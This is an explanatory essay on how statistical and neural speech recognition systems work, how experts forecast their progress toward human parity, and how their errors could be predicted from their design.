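# Predicting failures of systems that reach human performance by non-human routes

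## How can a machine transcribe speech without understanding it?

Automatic speech recognition, used in dictation programs, captioning services and voice assistants, converts speech into text. Engineers built the first electronic recognisers in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and for decades afterwards many people in the field assumed that a machine would need some grasp of what a speaker meant before it could transcribe the words. John Pierce of Bell Labs argued this in a 1969 letter, excerpted in slides from IEEE (2021). The systems that eventually worked have no built-in model of meaning. Engineers fit them to large collections of recordings and text, and in the 2010s research groups reported that the best of them had reached human parity, meaning they had the same error rate as human transcribers on the same test recordings.

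A system that transcribes speech without understanding it is hard to rely on because its failures are hard to predict. People can predict fairly well how other people will fail, because they have similar hearing and much the same experience. A machine with the same score may fail in entirely different places, and the score alone does not show where. Speech recognition is useful for studying this problem because the field is old, and experts recorded predictions about it long before the outcomes were known.

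### Choosing the most probable words

The standard formulation comes from a group at IBM that the engineer Frederick Jelinek led from 1972. Let A be the audio and W a sequence of words. The recogniser should output the W that is most probable given the audio, the W with the highest P(W|A). The IBM group had no practical way to estimate that quantity directly, since almost no recording ever occurs twice. Bayes' rule turns it into quantities that are easier to estimate:

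P(W|A) = P(A|W) P(W) / P(A)

The denominator P(A) is the same for every candidate W, so it cannot change which candidate wins. That leaves a search for the word sequence that maximises

P(A|W) P(W)

The first factor is the acoustic model, which scores how well the sound fits a given word sequence. The second is the language model, which scores how probable the word sequence is before any sound arrives. Jelinek says in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 talk, that IBM coined both terms. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written doctoral theses in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and they treated speech as a noisy channel. Words go in, a distorted signal comes out, and the receiver has to work out what the words were.

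Lee (2003), in *I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that*, gives a pair of phrases that sound alike: "you like your mother" and "your lie cured mother". Suppose that a mumbled recording fits the second phrase twice as well as the first, and that the language model gives the first a thousand times the probability of the second. The product then favours "you like your mother" by 500 to 1. (The same arithmetic can overrule a speaker who really did say the unlikely thing.)

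Nothing in the formula refers to what the words mean. IBM's first test material consisted of sentences that a small artificial grammar generated at random, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Volunteers read them aloud in a soundproof room. The sentences had the structure of English, but most made no sense, so even a listener who understood English perfectly would have had little meaning to help identify the words.

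### The acoustic model

Until about 2012, most recognisers computed P(A|W) with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through unseen states and produces something observable at each step. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a climatologist trying to work out which days of a past summer were hot and which were cold from a man's diary of how many ice creams he ate each day. The summer starts hot with probability 0.8. A hot day is followed by another hot day with probability 0.6 and by a cold one with probability 0.4. The man eats three ice creams on 40% of hot days, and one on 20% of hot days and 50% of cold days. If the diary begins "three, one", then hot followed by cold scores 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.064, while two hot days score 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.038. Sequences that start cold score far lower, so the best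 guess is a hot day followed by a cold one.

In speech recognition, the hidden states are parts of sounds and the observations are short slices of audio. IBM's system cut the signal into slices a hundredth of a second long and replaced each with one of 200 symbols. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word, so the engineers could model a word by joining the models of its sounds, and a sentence by joining the models of its words. The number of possible state sequences grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but the Viterbi algorithm keeps the search manageable by retaining only the best path into each state at each step.

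The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each slice of audio depends only on the state that produced it. Real speech violates both assumptions, since a speaker's mouth is already moving towards the next sound while finishing the current one. IBM partly addressed this by giving each sound a separate model for every pair of neighbours. With about 50 sounds, that makes 125,000 models, too many to fit, so the group used a statistical procedure to merge similar contexts.

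The standard training procedure, the Baum-Welch algorithm, estimates the probabilities from recordings, so experts don't have to supply them by hand. It starts from rough values and uses them to estimate how often the recordings passed through each state and each transition. It then resets the values to match those estimated counts and repeats until the values settle. The recordings don't have to be marked to show where one sound stops and the next begins.

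### The language model

What word is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully"? Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, suggest blue, green or clear, and probably not refrigerator. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of such guesses, each word given all the words before it. But most long histories have never occurred before, so there is nothing to count. An n-gram model therefore looks only at the last n − 1 words. With n = 3 it is a trigram model:

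P(W) ≈ P(w₁,w₂) × P(w₃|w₁,w₂) × P(w₄|w₂,w₃) × …

For the Walden Pond sentence, a trigram model uses only the words "so beautifully" to predict the next word, so it can't take the earlier mention of the pond into account. In an abstract, Jelinek described the craft of language modeling as deciding which histories to treat as equivalent. A trigram model treats any two histories as equivalent if they end in the same two words.

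The starting estimate of each probability is the number of times the three words occur together in the training text, divided by the number of times the first two do. IBM's 5,000-word vocabulary allows 125 billion different three-word sequences, and no collection of office letters contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A sequence missing from the text would get probability zero, which would make the whole product zero, and the recogniser would be certain to make an error whenever somebody said it. Smoothing avoids this by moving some probability to unseen sequences. IBM at first used a weighted average of three frequencies: the word after the previous two words, the word after the previous one, and the word by itself.

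### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training changes step by step to reduce errors on examples. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the field adopted these networks. By around 1990 researchers were training them to classify slices of audio by speech sound and feeding the results into a hidden Markov model. These hybrids did nearly as well as the standard systems, but computers were then too slow for large ones, and one group had to design its own circuit boards. With faster processors and more layers, the hybrids overtook the older acoustic models by 2012, though the language model was still a separate component.

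Later designs use one network from audio to text. In encoder-decoder models, an encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, and a decoder produces the transcript a letter or word fragment at a time. The decoder assigns each possible next piece a probability based on the audio and the text so far. Training raises the probability of the correct next piece in human transcripts. The network thus estimates P(W|A) directly, which IBM had to do indirectly through its formula. OpenAI's Whisper, the best-known example, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech.

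Such a design still models P(W), but not in a separate component. Jurafsky and Martin call the decoder "essentially a conditional language model", because it learns from the transcripts which text tends to follow which. A rival design, connectionist temporal classification, labels each moment of audio independently of the labels on other moments. It doesn't learn these patterns, so engineers have to add a separate language model to get good results. Both designs therefore depend on the statistics of word sequences as well as on the sound.

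### Measuring errors and uncertainty

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with a reference transcript made by people, using as few changes as possible, and counts the words substituted, deleted and inserted. The total, divided by the number of words in the reference, is the WER. Suppose somebody says "recognize speech using common sense" and the output is "wreck a nice beach using common sense":

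| Reference | recognize | – | – | speech | using | common | sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | wreck | a | nice | beach | using | common | sense |
| Error | substitution | insertion | insertion | substitution | | | |

Two substitutions and two insertions over five reference words give a word error rate of 4/5, or 80%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. It also counts errors on all words equally. Jurafsky and Martin note that most researchers would like an error on "Tuesday" to count more than an error on "of", but that no one has found a weighting that suits every use.

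Perplexity measures the language model alone. It is the number of equally likely words that would make the next word just as hard to predict, and its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits. A string of random digits has a perplexity of 10, or about 3.3 bits per digit. Course slides from Wellesley College give figures for models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. A model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word lowers it to 170, and using the previous two lowers it to 109. Two words of context therefore cut perplexity by almost nine tenths, and entropy from about 9.9 bits to 6.8, with no grammar and no knowledge of finance.

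### Why IBM did not copy people

According to Jelinek, the project began because IBM worried that computers would become powerful enough for customers to stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. A task force recommended a research group, which started in early 1972. Management thought the group would need linguists and lent it three. In about 1978, the group turned from artificial sentences to real office correspondence and needed a language model for real English. One of the linguists, Stan Petrick, had said, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never made one, and the group settled on trigrams at the suggestion of the computer scientist John Cocke.

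By 1987 Jelinek was describing the approach as a principle. "We thought it was wrong to ask a machine to emulate people," he told an IBM magazine, as quoted in IBM's company history *Speech recognition*. He said that machines move on wheels and fly without flapping their wings, and that his group had looked for the way of recognising speech that was natural for a machine. William Dersch, whose Shoebox machine recognised sixteen spoken words, had already made a similar argument at IBM in 1961, when he compared copying human hearing to designing an aeroplane by copying a bird's feathers.

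The later account suggests that the group was less doctrinaire. Two information theorists applied the mathematics they knew, and trigrams filled a gap that grammarians had not. Jelinek recalls that the group's members were "sure" a grammatical model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, planning to extract the grammar from it statistically. So the group was committed to learning from data, and it had left out linguistic structure largely because that was what had worked so far.

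### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked statistical models of language well before IBM built any. In 1957 he compared the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. He argued that neither had presumably ever occurred, so a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English, although any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one". At an MIT symposium in 2011 he granted that the statistical approach had had some successes, but said its practitioners counted the mere "approximating" of "unanalyzed data" as success, which he thought was new in the history of science.

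The computer scientist Peter Norvig answered these charges in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. The argument from unseen sentences fails because smoothing gives such sentences a probability above zero. Fernando Pereira had trained a model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical string a probability 200,000 times that of its reverse. Norvig trained a cruder model on books printed between 1800 and 1954 and got a ratio of about 10,000.

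Norvig partly accepts another of Chomsky's arguments. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles", the verb has to agree with "she" however many times "ever" comes between them. A model with a fixed window of words cannot link the two words once the gap exceeds the window. Norvig agrees that this is a flaw in such models, but says it does not apply to probabilistic models in general, some of which use grammatical trees.

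Norvig and Chomsky disagree more deeply about whether the machine does the job in the right way. As Norvig reconstructs Chomsky's view, people start from a meaning, give it a grammatical structure, and turn the structure into words. On this view, they use no probabilities and don't choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the previous two in a table. Norvig replies that this may be a fair description of speaking, since the speaker already knows the message. But a listener has a noisy, ambiguous signal and must decide what the speaker most likely meant, which is a question about probability for both people and machines.

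Norvig is plainly right on the narrow question of unseen sentences. But Lee, who also works in the statistical tradition, calls Chomsky's worry about missing data "remarkably prescient", because even billions of words of text leave out ordinary phrases. On the larger question, Norvig and Chomsky are closer than they sound. Norvig writes that nobody proposes word-chain models by themselves as a serious account of human language, and he claims that people also use probabilities, but of some richer kind. So both accept that a trigram recogniser does not work as a listener does. Chomsky took that as a reason to doubt the recogniser's scientific value, which is separate from its accuracy. We cannot predict from his argument alone which words such a recogniser will get wrong.

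### What makes a route non-human

A system takes a non-human route when it reaches human-level scores with training data, information or internal processing unlike what people use for the same task. Each of these can differ independently of the others. The training data may differ in kind or amount. In an argument that Norvig quotes, Chomsky put a childhood at 10⁸ seconds, or about 28,000 hours, and Whisper was trained on about 24 times as many hours of recordings. The information available during the task may also differ. A person at a dinner table can see who is talking and knows what the conversation is about, whereas a standard recogniser receives only the sound. Even with the same data and information, the processing may differ, as a table of word triples differs from whatever goes on in a listener's head.

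The route is also only partly non-human. The speech engineer Hynek Hermansky and colleagues have pointed out that common engineering techniques often match properties of human hearing, even when their inventors were not trying to imitate the ear. For example, many recognisers take as input a spectrum on the mel scale, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, much as listeners do. When machine and ear agree like this, human experience may be a fair guide to where the machine will make errors.

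A machine's test result may mislead about cases the test left out. When a person passes a test, other people infer a good deal about such cases. Someone who can transcribe a telephone call between strangers can presumably also tell when nobody is speaking. This inference works because people with the abilities needed to pass nearly always have other abilities too. For a machine, that link needs separate evidence. Norvig gives a useful example, though for another purpose. If each of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other, there are 36 handshakes. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the right number for any attendance from zero to nine, and so does a ten-entry table, so testing within that range cannot distinguish them. With a tenth justice, the formula gives 45, but the table has no entry.

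The tenth justice is out-of-distribution input, which differs systematically from the data a system was trained on. For a speech recogniser, this might be a new accent, a noisier room or another subject of conversation. A learned system usually handles such input worse than the table does, because it produces an answer anyway. One way that answer can be wrong is misgeneralization, in which the system applies to such input a rule that fitted its training data but is not the one its designers intended.

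A toy from the 1920s shows how such a rule can look right. Radio Rex was a celluloid dog that sprang forward when somebody called its name. Jurafsky and Martin explain that sound energy at around 500 hertz released a spring, and that the vowel in "Rex" has a strong resonance near that frequency. Nobody trained Rex, but a recogniser trained only on men's voices might learn a similar rule, and it would do well on any test that used only men's voices. Children have shorter vocal tracts, which raise this resonance. Watching Rex respond to its owner would have given no reason to expect that it would ignore some children and jump at other noises of the right frequency, but someone who knew about the spring could have predicted both.

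## Did experts foresee how far data-driven speech recognition would get?

Experts have made many dated forecasts of how accurate speech recognition could become and how soon. They seldom defined success, so whether a forecast was right depends on what counts as human level. The clearest standard is performance on a single test. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that a Microsoft system had a word error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM researchers replied in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that parity on these calls was attainable but that nobody had achieved it yet. Everyday speech is a harder standard, and machines still fell short of it some years later. Hannun (2021),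 in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, wrote that "in most settings humans understand speech better than machines do".

### Pierce's phonetic typewriter

In a 1969 letter, Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that would type whatever anybody said to it, was impossible unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. He wrote that spoken English is in general "simply not recognizable phoneme by phoneme or word by word" (a phoneme is a single speech sound), and that people follow it because they have a general sense of what the conversation is about and can guess what the speaker said. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) recounts one of his examples, in which native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Both hear the same sound, so the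 difference must lie in what they already know.

According to Furui, the letter halted speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

A draft reply from November 1969 survives in the computer files of the AI researcher John McCarthy. The draft grants that speakers often leave out sounds, and that typing what they said in standard English often requires understanding. It then makes four points against Pierce's conclusion:

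- Nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from phonetic and grammatical clues alone.
- A machine might produce a phonetic transcript that people could read and other programs could process further.
- When somebody speaks directly to a computer, the program may know which messages would make sense, as a human listener would.
- Research on meaning was advancing, though even more slowly than speech recognition, and engineers could connect the two when it was ready.

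Pierce also saw no economically sound use for the recognisers of the day, which handled small vocabularies with about 95% accuracy. The draft predicted useful results in limited settings after a few more years and another tenfold gain in computer speed. Those results did come, but they took longer than a few years. By the early 1990s, companies had put tens of thousands of small-vocabulary systems into use.

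The point about phonetic and grammatical clues was the best of the four on the larger question, because it left the limit to be determined by experiment. The hope that research on meaning would arrive in time to help did not come true. None of the four points mentions counting which words follow which, and the draft seems to reflect Pierce's assumption that a complete solution would need understanding.

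Pierce was probably right that people use what they know to recognize speech. Furui, who had worked on speech recognition since 1970, agreed in 2015 that listeners rely on a large store of remembered knowledge to predict what they are about to hear. Pierce's mistake was to infer that a machine would need the same kind of knowledge. Better versions of the trigram model's word prediction, combined with better acoustic models, were enough for Switchboard. One could say in Pierce's defence that he wrote about a general typewriter, whereas Switchboard callers talk about an assigned topic over a telephone line. A weaker defence is that the language models of 2016 had acquired a knowledge of English from their training text, since he also asked for a native speaker's intelligence, and nobody claimed that for the Microsoft system.

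His assumption lasted for decades. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes a study group that recommended in 1971 that recognisers draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Many people expected the upper levels to require breakthroughs in AI, and AI experts doubted that anything as simple as a Markov process could represent them. David Nahamoo recalls in Wang's *IBM's Superhuman Speech* that he joined IBM's speech group in 1982 although his professors had told him he would get nowhere with the subject in his lifetime. In 1989, when IBM had been using trigrams for about ten years, a Bell Labs abstract, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, still called transcription "arguably impossible to achieve without some ability to understand the message".

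### Would more of the same be enough?

By the early 1990s the statistical approach dominated, and researchers disagreed about whether improving it step by step would ever lead to human performance. They debated this at a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, held by early 1993. In *Speech Recognition Technology*, Levinson reports opening the discussion by asking the speakers, John Makhoul and Frederick Jelinek, how their best laboratory systems compared with people. Both speakers and many of the participants replied that the machines' error rates were only ten times those of people. They also expected future systems with human-like performance to strongly resemble existing ones in structure and methods.

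Levinson and a few others rejected both claims. He compared speech recognition to astronomy before Newton. Ptolemy's followers could predict the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles, and at first they did so more accurately than the people who put the sun at the centre. But their theory didn't explain the forces that moved the planets. Levinson thought transcription was like computing positions and meaning was like force, so a machine that could extract the meaning would get the words as a by-product. He considered it "highly unlikely" that incremental work would lead to machines that could cope with ordinary talk in ordinary surroundings. He expected progress to be painfully slow, with human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between about 2033 and 2043.

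The majority did better at predicting what the first parity system would look like. Microsoft's system still had acoustic models and language models, as IBM's had in the 1970s, although both now relied heavily on neural networks. One of its training methods, lattice-free maximum mutual information, adjusts the acoustic model so that the correct transcript scores higher than the alternatives. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes IBM's use of this method in its 2004 system. Less than three years before the parity paper, its co-author Xuedong Huang had written with Baker and Reddy that the basic algorithms had "not changed substantially in 40 years". The resemblance did not last, as Whisper, released in 2022, uses a single network instead of separate acoustic and language models.

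The majority's figure for the gap was also about right. In a 1997 comparison on tasks from strings of digits to spontaneous telephone speech, Richard Lippmann found machines roughly a factor of ten behind people. Levinson objected to the word "only" because he doubted that anyone knew how to close the gap.

The gap between machines and people did close on Switchboard, about 23 years after the colloquium and without a shift from words to meaning, so Levinson was wrong about what a machine would need for that test. His forecast for ordinary talk is not due until the 2030s. He had also warned that researchers tended to choose tasks that suited their systems. The example at the colloquium was a set of spoken enquiries about air travel. Some participants thought the best programs already handled these nearly as well as people did. Levinson doubted it, and added that the task was so artificial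 that matching people on it would prove little.

### Extrapolating from the data

Levinson borrowed a warning from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus: climbing a tree takes you closer to the moon, but the progress stops at the top of the tree. In 2003 the speech researcher Roger Moore tried to calculate how far the climb would have to go. Moore, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, took published error rates for recognisers of broadcast news trained on different amounts of speech:

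| Hours of training speech | 8 | 17 | 28 | 76 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 26.4% | 25.2% | 24.3% | 22.4% | 21.0% |

Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, these points lie close to a straight line. Going from 8 to 140 hours multiplies the data by 17.5, or 1.24 powers of ten, and lowers the WER by 5.4 points. That is about 4.3 points for every tenfold increase:

WER(h) ≈ 26.4 − 4.34 × log₁₀(h/8)

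The line reaches zero at about 9.6 million hours. Moore estimated the requirement at 3 to 10 million hours from this study, and at 600,000 to 800,000 hours from a second study by the same group.

He then compared these figures with how much speech people hear. Studies of families suggested that children hear about 1,000 hours by the age of two and 10,000 by the age of ten, when they already recognise speech well. For adults he assumed two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day, or about 150,000 hours by the age of 80. A recogniser trained on a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours would still have a WER of between 10% and 20%. Bringing the WER close to zero would take between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed a change of approach that would make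 the line steeper.

His estimate of the quantity looks very good, since Whisper's 680,000 hours fall inside the range from the second study. OpenAI's researchers also tested the effect of quantity directly in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They trained medium-sized models on samples of the data and averaged the English WER over twelve test sets. The last column below converts each improvement into Moore's units.

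| Hours of training speech | WER | Fall in WER per tenfold increase, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | – |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 36 points |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 17 points |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 7 points |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 4.7 points |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 0.9 points |

This is far from a straight line. The early hours helped far more than Moore's slope would suggest, and the last 600,000 or so hardly helped at all. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the models may have been too small or too briefly trained to benefit from so much data, or that more data may have been of little further use. The WER was also far from zero. Yet on 25 recordings that the researchers gave to professional transcription services, the four services that used only people beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. Zero was the wrong target, because people don't reach it either. Moore's line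 reaches a WER of 5.9% (the transcribers' rate on Switchboard, a different test) at about 420,000 hours, less than a twentieth of the hours it needs to reach zero.

The choice of curve matters even more. *OWLS* (2025), a study of how multilingual recognisers improve with scale, uses a power law:

WER(x) = β xᵅ

Here x is the amount of data, model size or computation, and α is negative, so each tenfold increase in x removes a fixed share of the remaining errors and the WER never reaches zero. A power law drawn through the first and last of Moore's broadcast-news figures has α ≈ −0.08, so ten times the data removes about 17% of the errors. Both the power law and the straight line pass within half a percentage point of the three measurements in between. But the power law reaches 5.9% only at about 1.1 billion hours, over 2,000 times as many as the line. Nobody could have told from Moore's data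 which curve was right, so the match with Whisper is mostly luck.

Moore's conclusion that speech recognition needed a new approach has held up better than his estimate of the data required. Neural networks were the kind of change he had asked for. In early experiments, they did no better than the older acoustic models with three hours of training speech, but made 30% fewer errors with 2,000 hours. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that neural networks gained more from each additional hour. The parity system of 2016 also came well before anyone is known to have trained on 600,000 hours of labelled speech. The largest labelled collection that OpenAI's researchers mention from before 2018 had 12,000 hours. Still, Moore had hoped for methods that would get more out of existing data, and neural networks also made it more worthwhile to collect new data, which companies then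 did.

### What the field expected

Every six years since 1997, somebody has surveyed the people attending a leading speech recognition workshop, known as ASRU. Respondents put a year on each of a list of statements, or answer "never". One of the statements is that speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber. Two others, added in 2003, are that most recognisers have completely abandoned n-grams and that most have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the results:

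| Survey | Respondents | Matching an average transcriber (median) | "Never" match | Abandoning n-grams (median) | Abandoning hidden Markov models (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | – | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 2100 | 2040 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | 2045 | 2033 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 2030 | 2025 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% | 2030 | 2025 |

If the Switchboard result counts as matching an average transcriber, the first survey, in 1997, was the most accurate. Its median was four years too late, while the medians of 2003, 2009 and 2015 were too late by 14, 19 and 14 years. The forecasts therefore got worse after six more years of evidence, and worse again after twelve. Among the 2009 respondents, Moore and Marxer found no correlation between experience in the field and optimism. The workshop had considered even the 1997 answers too negative to publish,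 because of what funding agencies might think, and they did not appear until 2005.

In 2021, five years after Microsoft's announcement, the median was still 2030. The respondents evidently didn't think a tie on Switchboard settled the question, and if they had everyday speech in mind, it is too early to judge their forecast. The survey had only 21 respondents, so it is also weak evidence of what the field believed.

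The answers about methods were further off. In 2003 the median year for human accuracy was 2030, but the median for the end of n-grams was 2100, and 47% of respondents said n-grams would never disappear. For hidden Markov models, 41% said never. The medians come from separate questions, so they don't show what any one person believed, but they suggest that the field expected to reach human accuracy with its existing tools, as the majority at the colloquium did. By 2015 the date for n-grams had moved forward by 70 years, and Whisper later used neither n-grams nor hidden Markov models.

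Individual experts were usually too optimistic when they looked only a few years ahead. In 1976 Raj Reddy, a pioneer of the field, predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years, but it took longer. When somebody at NTT asked Furui around 1990 how long human-level recognition would take, he replied, "Please wait another 20 years." Twenty-five years later he wrote that recognisers were useful but still far from human level. In January 2006 Nahamoo told a reporter that IBM's goal was performance comparable to humans "in the next five years" (Peterson, 2006, *IBM Strives for Superhuman Speech Tech*). This was more a goal than a forecast, but even the Switchboard result took twice as long.

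Huang was an exception. In 2014 he and his co-authors expected speech recognition to pass the Turing test within 40 years, with the ultimate aim of matching people in everyday situations. In January 2016 he said parity was likely within three years, as Moore records in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, an online timeline of the field. His group announced it nine months later. The two forecasts are consistent because the target had changed from everyday speech to something a team could test. Huang also had information that outsiders lacked, since the project had started in December 2015, according to Microsoft's *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*.

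### A premature obituary

The most confident forecast of a limit on accuracy came shortly before the biggest improvement. In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published *Rest in Peas*, an essay on what he called the unrecognised death of speech recognition. He argued that accuracy had stopped rising in 2001 at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%, and that more data and computing power had not helped. He wrote that language has too many possible sentences for any collection to cover, and that recognisers tend to replace the rare words that carry the meaning with more common words that sound similar. He took researchers' new interest in copying human abilities as an admission that speech recognition would have to wait for artificial intelligence.

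Fortner had reasons to be pessimistic. Moore's timeline describes a consensus at a 2003 conference that existing methods were "running out of steam". In 2002, the US defence research agency DARPA had begun a programme called EARS, which aimed to cut errors on conversational speech to a fifth of their existing level in five years. Woodland (2004), in *STT Overview*, calculated that errors would have to fall by an average of 27% a year. DARPA cancelled the programme in March 2005, halfway through.

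But accuracy kept rising after 2001. Chen and colleagues reported that IBM's 2004 system had a WER of 16.1% on telephone conversations from the 2003 evaluation, compared with 20.4% for the best system of 2003. IBM had improved its methods and used about ten times as much training speech. A 21% cut in a year fell short of DARPA's target, but it was real progress, and the result was published four years before Fortner's essay. IBM's figures also come from tests that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2003 and 2004, although Fortner wrote that NIST had last tested conversational speech in 2002.

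The speech engineer Roberto Pieraccini replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure is meaningless without a stated task, and that recognisers tuned for a particular use did far better than 80%. He also predicted that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better recipe. It was a good guess, though he gave no method or date. In August 2011, fifteen months after the essay, Microsoft announced that deep neural networks had cut the WER on Switchboard by a third, to 18.5%. (IBM used a different test, so the figures are not comparable.) Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft had pioneered the approach together.

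Fortner was right that recognisers make the substitutions he described. But that tendency doesn't determine how often the error will happen, so it gave him no reason to expect accuracy to stop at 80% rather than 90% or 95%. He based the 80% figure on a graph that had levelled off.

Hannun made a more careful claim about a ceiling in 2021. He thought that on clips of less than ten seconds, heard out of context, recognisers had reached or would soon reach the lowest error rate that the sound itself allows. Further gains would have to come from context, such as the topic, earlier conversation or the speaker's lips. He cited an experiment in which giving a recogniser the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised correctly from 2.4% to 73.5%. Pierce had said that listeners depend on this kind of knowledge. The contact list supplied some of it as a list of names, without requiring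 any understanding of who the people were.

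## Could its early failures be predicted from its design?

From the design of speech recognisers, one would expect the substitutions that Fortner described, in which common words replace rare ones that sound similar. Errors should tend towards probable word sequences, because the language model gives those higher scores. Accuracy should also collapse when the sound differs from the training recordings, because the acoustic model was fitted only to those recordings. An engineer could have derived both predictions in the 1970s, and by the late 1990s there were enough experiments to start checking them. Researchers now reason about LLMs in a similar way.

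### How a language model overrules the sound

Suppose somebody says a phrase S, and the recogniser is also considering a similar-sounding rival, R. The formula compares them by multiplying two ratios, one from the acoustic model and one from the language model:

P(S|A) / P(R|A) = [P(A|S) / P(A|R)] × [P(S) / P(R)]

Let the language model rate S as 50 times less probable than R. The outcome then depends on how clearly the sound favours S:

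| | Sound favours S by | Language model favours R by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 100 to 1 | 50 to 1 | S wins, 2 to 1 |
| Noisy room | 10 to 1 | 50 to 1 | R wins, 5 to 1 |

The noise hasn't made R sound better than S. It has only weakened the evidence for S until the language model could outweigh it.

The recogniser is working correctly when it does this. If both ratios are accurate, the speaker said R in five out of six recordings that sound like the noisy one. Choosing R therefore minimises errors, but every remaining error affects a speaker who said the less likely thing. A person with the same evidence would do well to make the same choice, so drift towards the probable is not unique to machines. A machine will drift more often than a person if it gets less evidence from the sound.

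Unfamiliar sound causes a different problem. An acoustic model trained on noisy recordings can become less certain when the input is noisy, which moves its ratio towards 1 to 1. A model trained only on quiet recordings has not learned to do this, so its ratio may be wrong. It might favour R by 10 to 1 when S was spoken, and even a neutral language model would not correct the error.

### People and machines on the same tasks

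Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997) compares the lowest published machine error rates on six sets of recordings with the lowest human error rates he could find.

| Material | People | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings with an error) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Queries to a naval database | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
| Nonsense sentences (people); naval queries with no grammar (machine) | 2% | 17% | 9 |
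| Newspaper sentences in car noise | about 1% | 12.8% | about 12 |
| Business news, cheap desk microphone | 0.8% | about 24% | 30 |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |

The comparison makes both the machines and the human listeners look better than they were. Engineers had tuned a different recogniser to each task, so no single one achieved all the machine results. Some of the listeners could replay the recordings, the experimenters corrected listeners' spelling of names, and the human figure for the desk microphone is a majority vote among three people.

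Lippmann concluded that the human advantage generally grows in noise and with more difficult speech. This is true if the gap is measured in percentage points, but the ratio of machine to human error rates was largest for clearly spoken digits, the easiest task. Context gives almost no help in recognizing a digit string, so the machine's errors there must come mainly from misidentifying the sounds.

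The row for nonsense sentences comes closest to testing the acoustic model alone. The machine transcribed ordinary queries, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea", with a setting that made each of its 1,000 words equally likely at every point. People can't ignore their knowledge of English, so three listeners instead heard 600 sentences that put random one-syllable words into a fixed frame, such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive". The listeners got 2% of the inserted words wrong, while the machine got 17% of its words wrong. With a simple grammar based on pairs of words, the machine's error rate fell to 3.6%. Lippmann inferred that the machine modelled sounds much worse than people do and relied heavily on context to compensate.

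The same figures suggest that people benefit from context at least as much. One listener who transcribed the naval queries missed three words out of 2,561. The error rate on meaningful sentences was therefore twentyfold lower for people and fivefold lower for the machine, although the human figures come from different sentences and one of them from a single listener. Lippmann also cites an informal game in which people guessed the next word of a sentence and beat trigram models by a factor of three or more in perplexity. People seem to have been better at both predicting words and recognizing sounds, and the machine differed from them in how badly it did without context.

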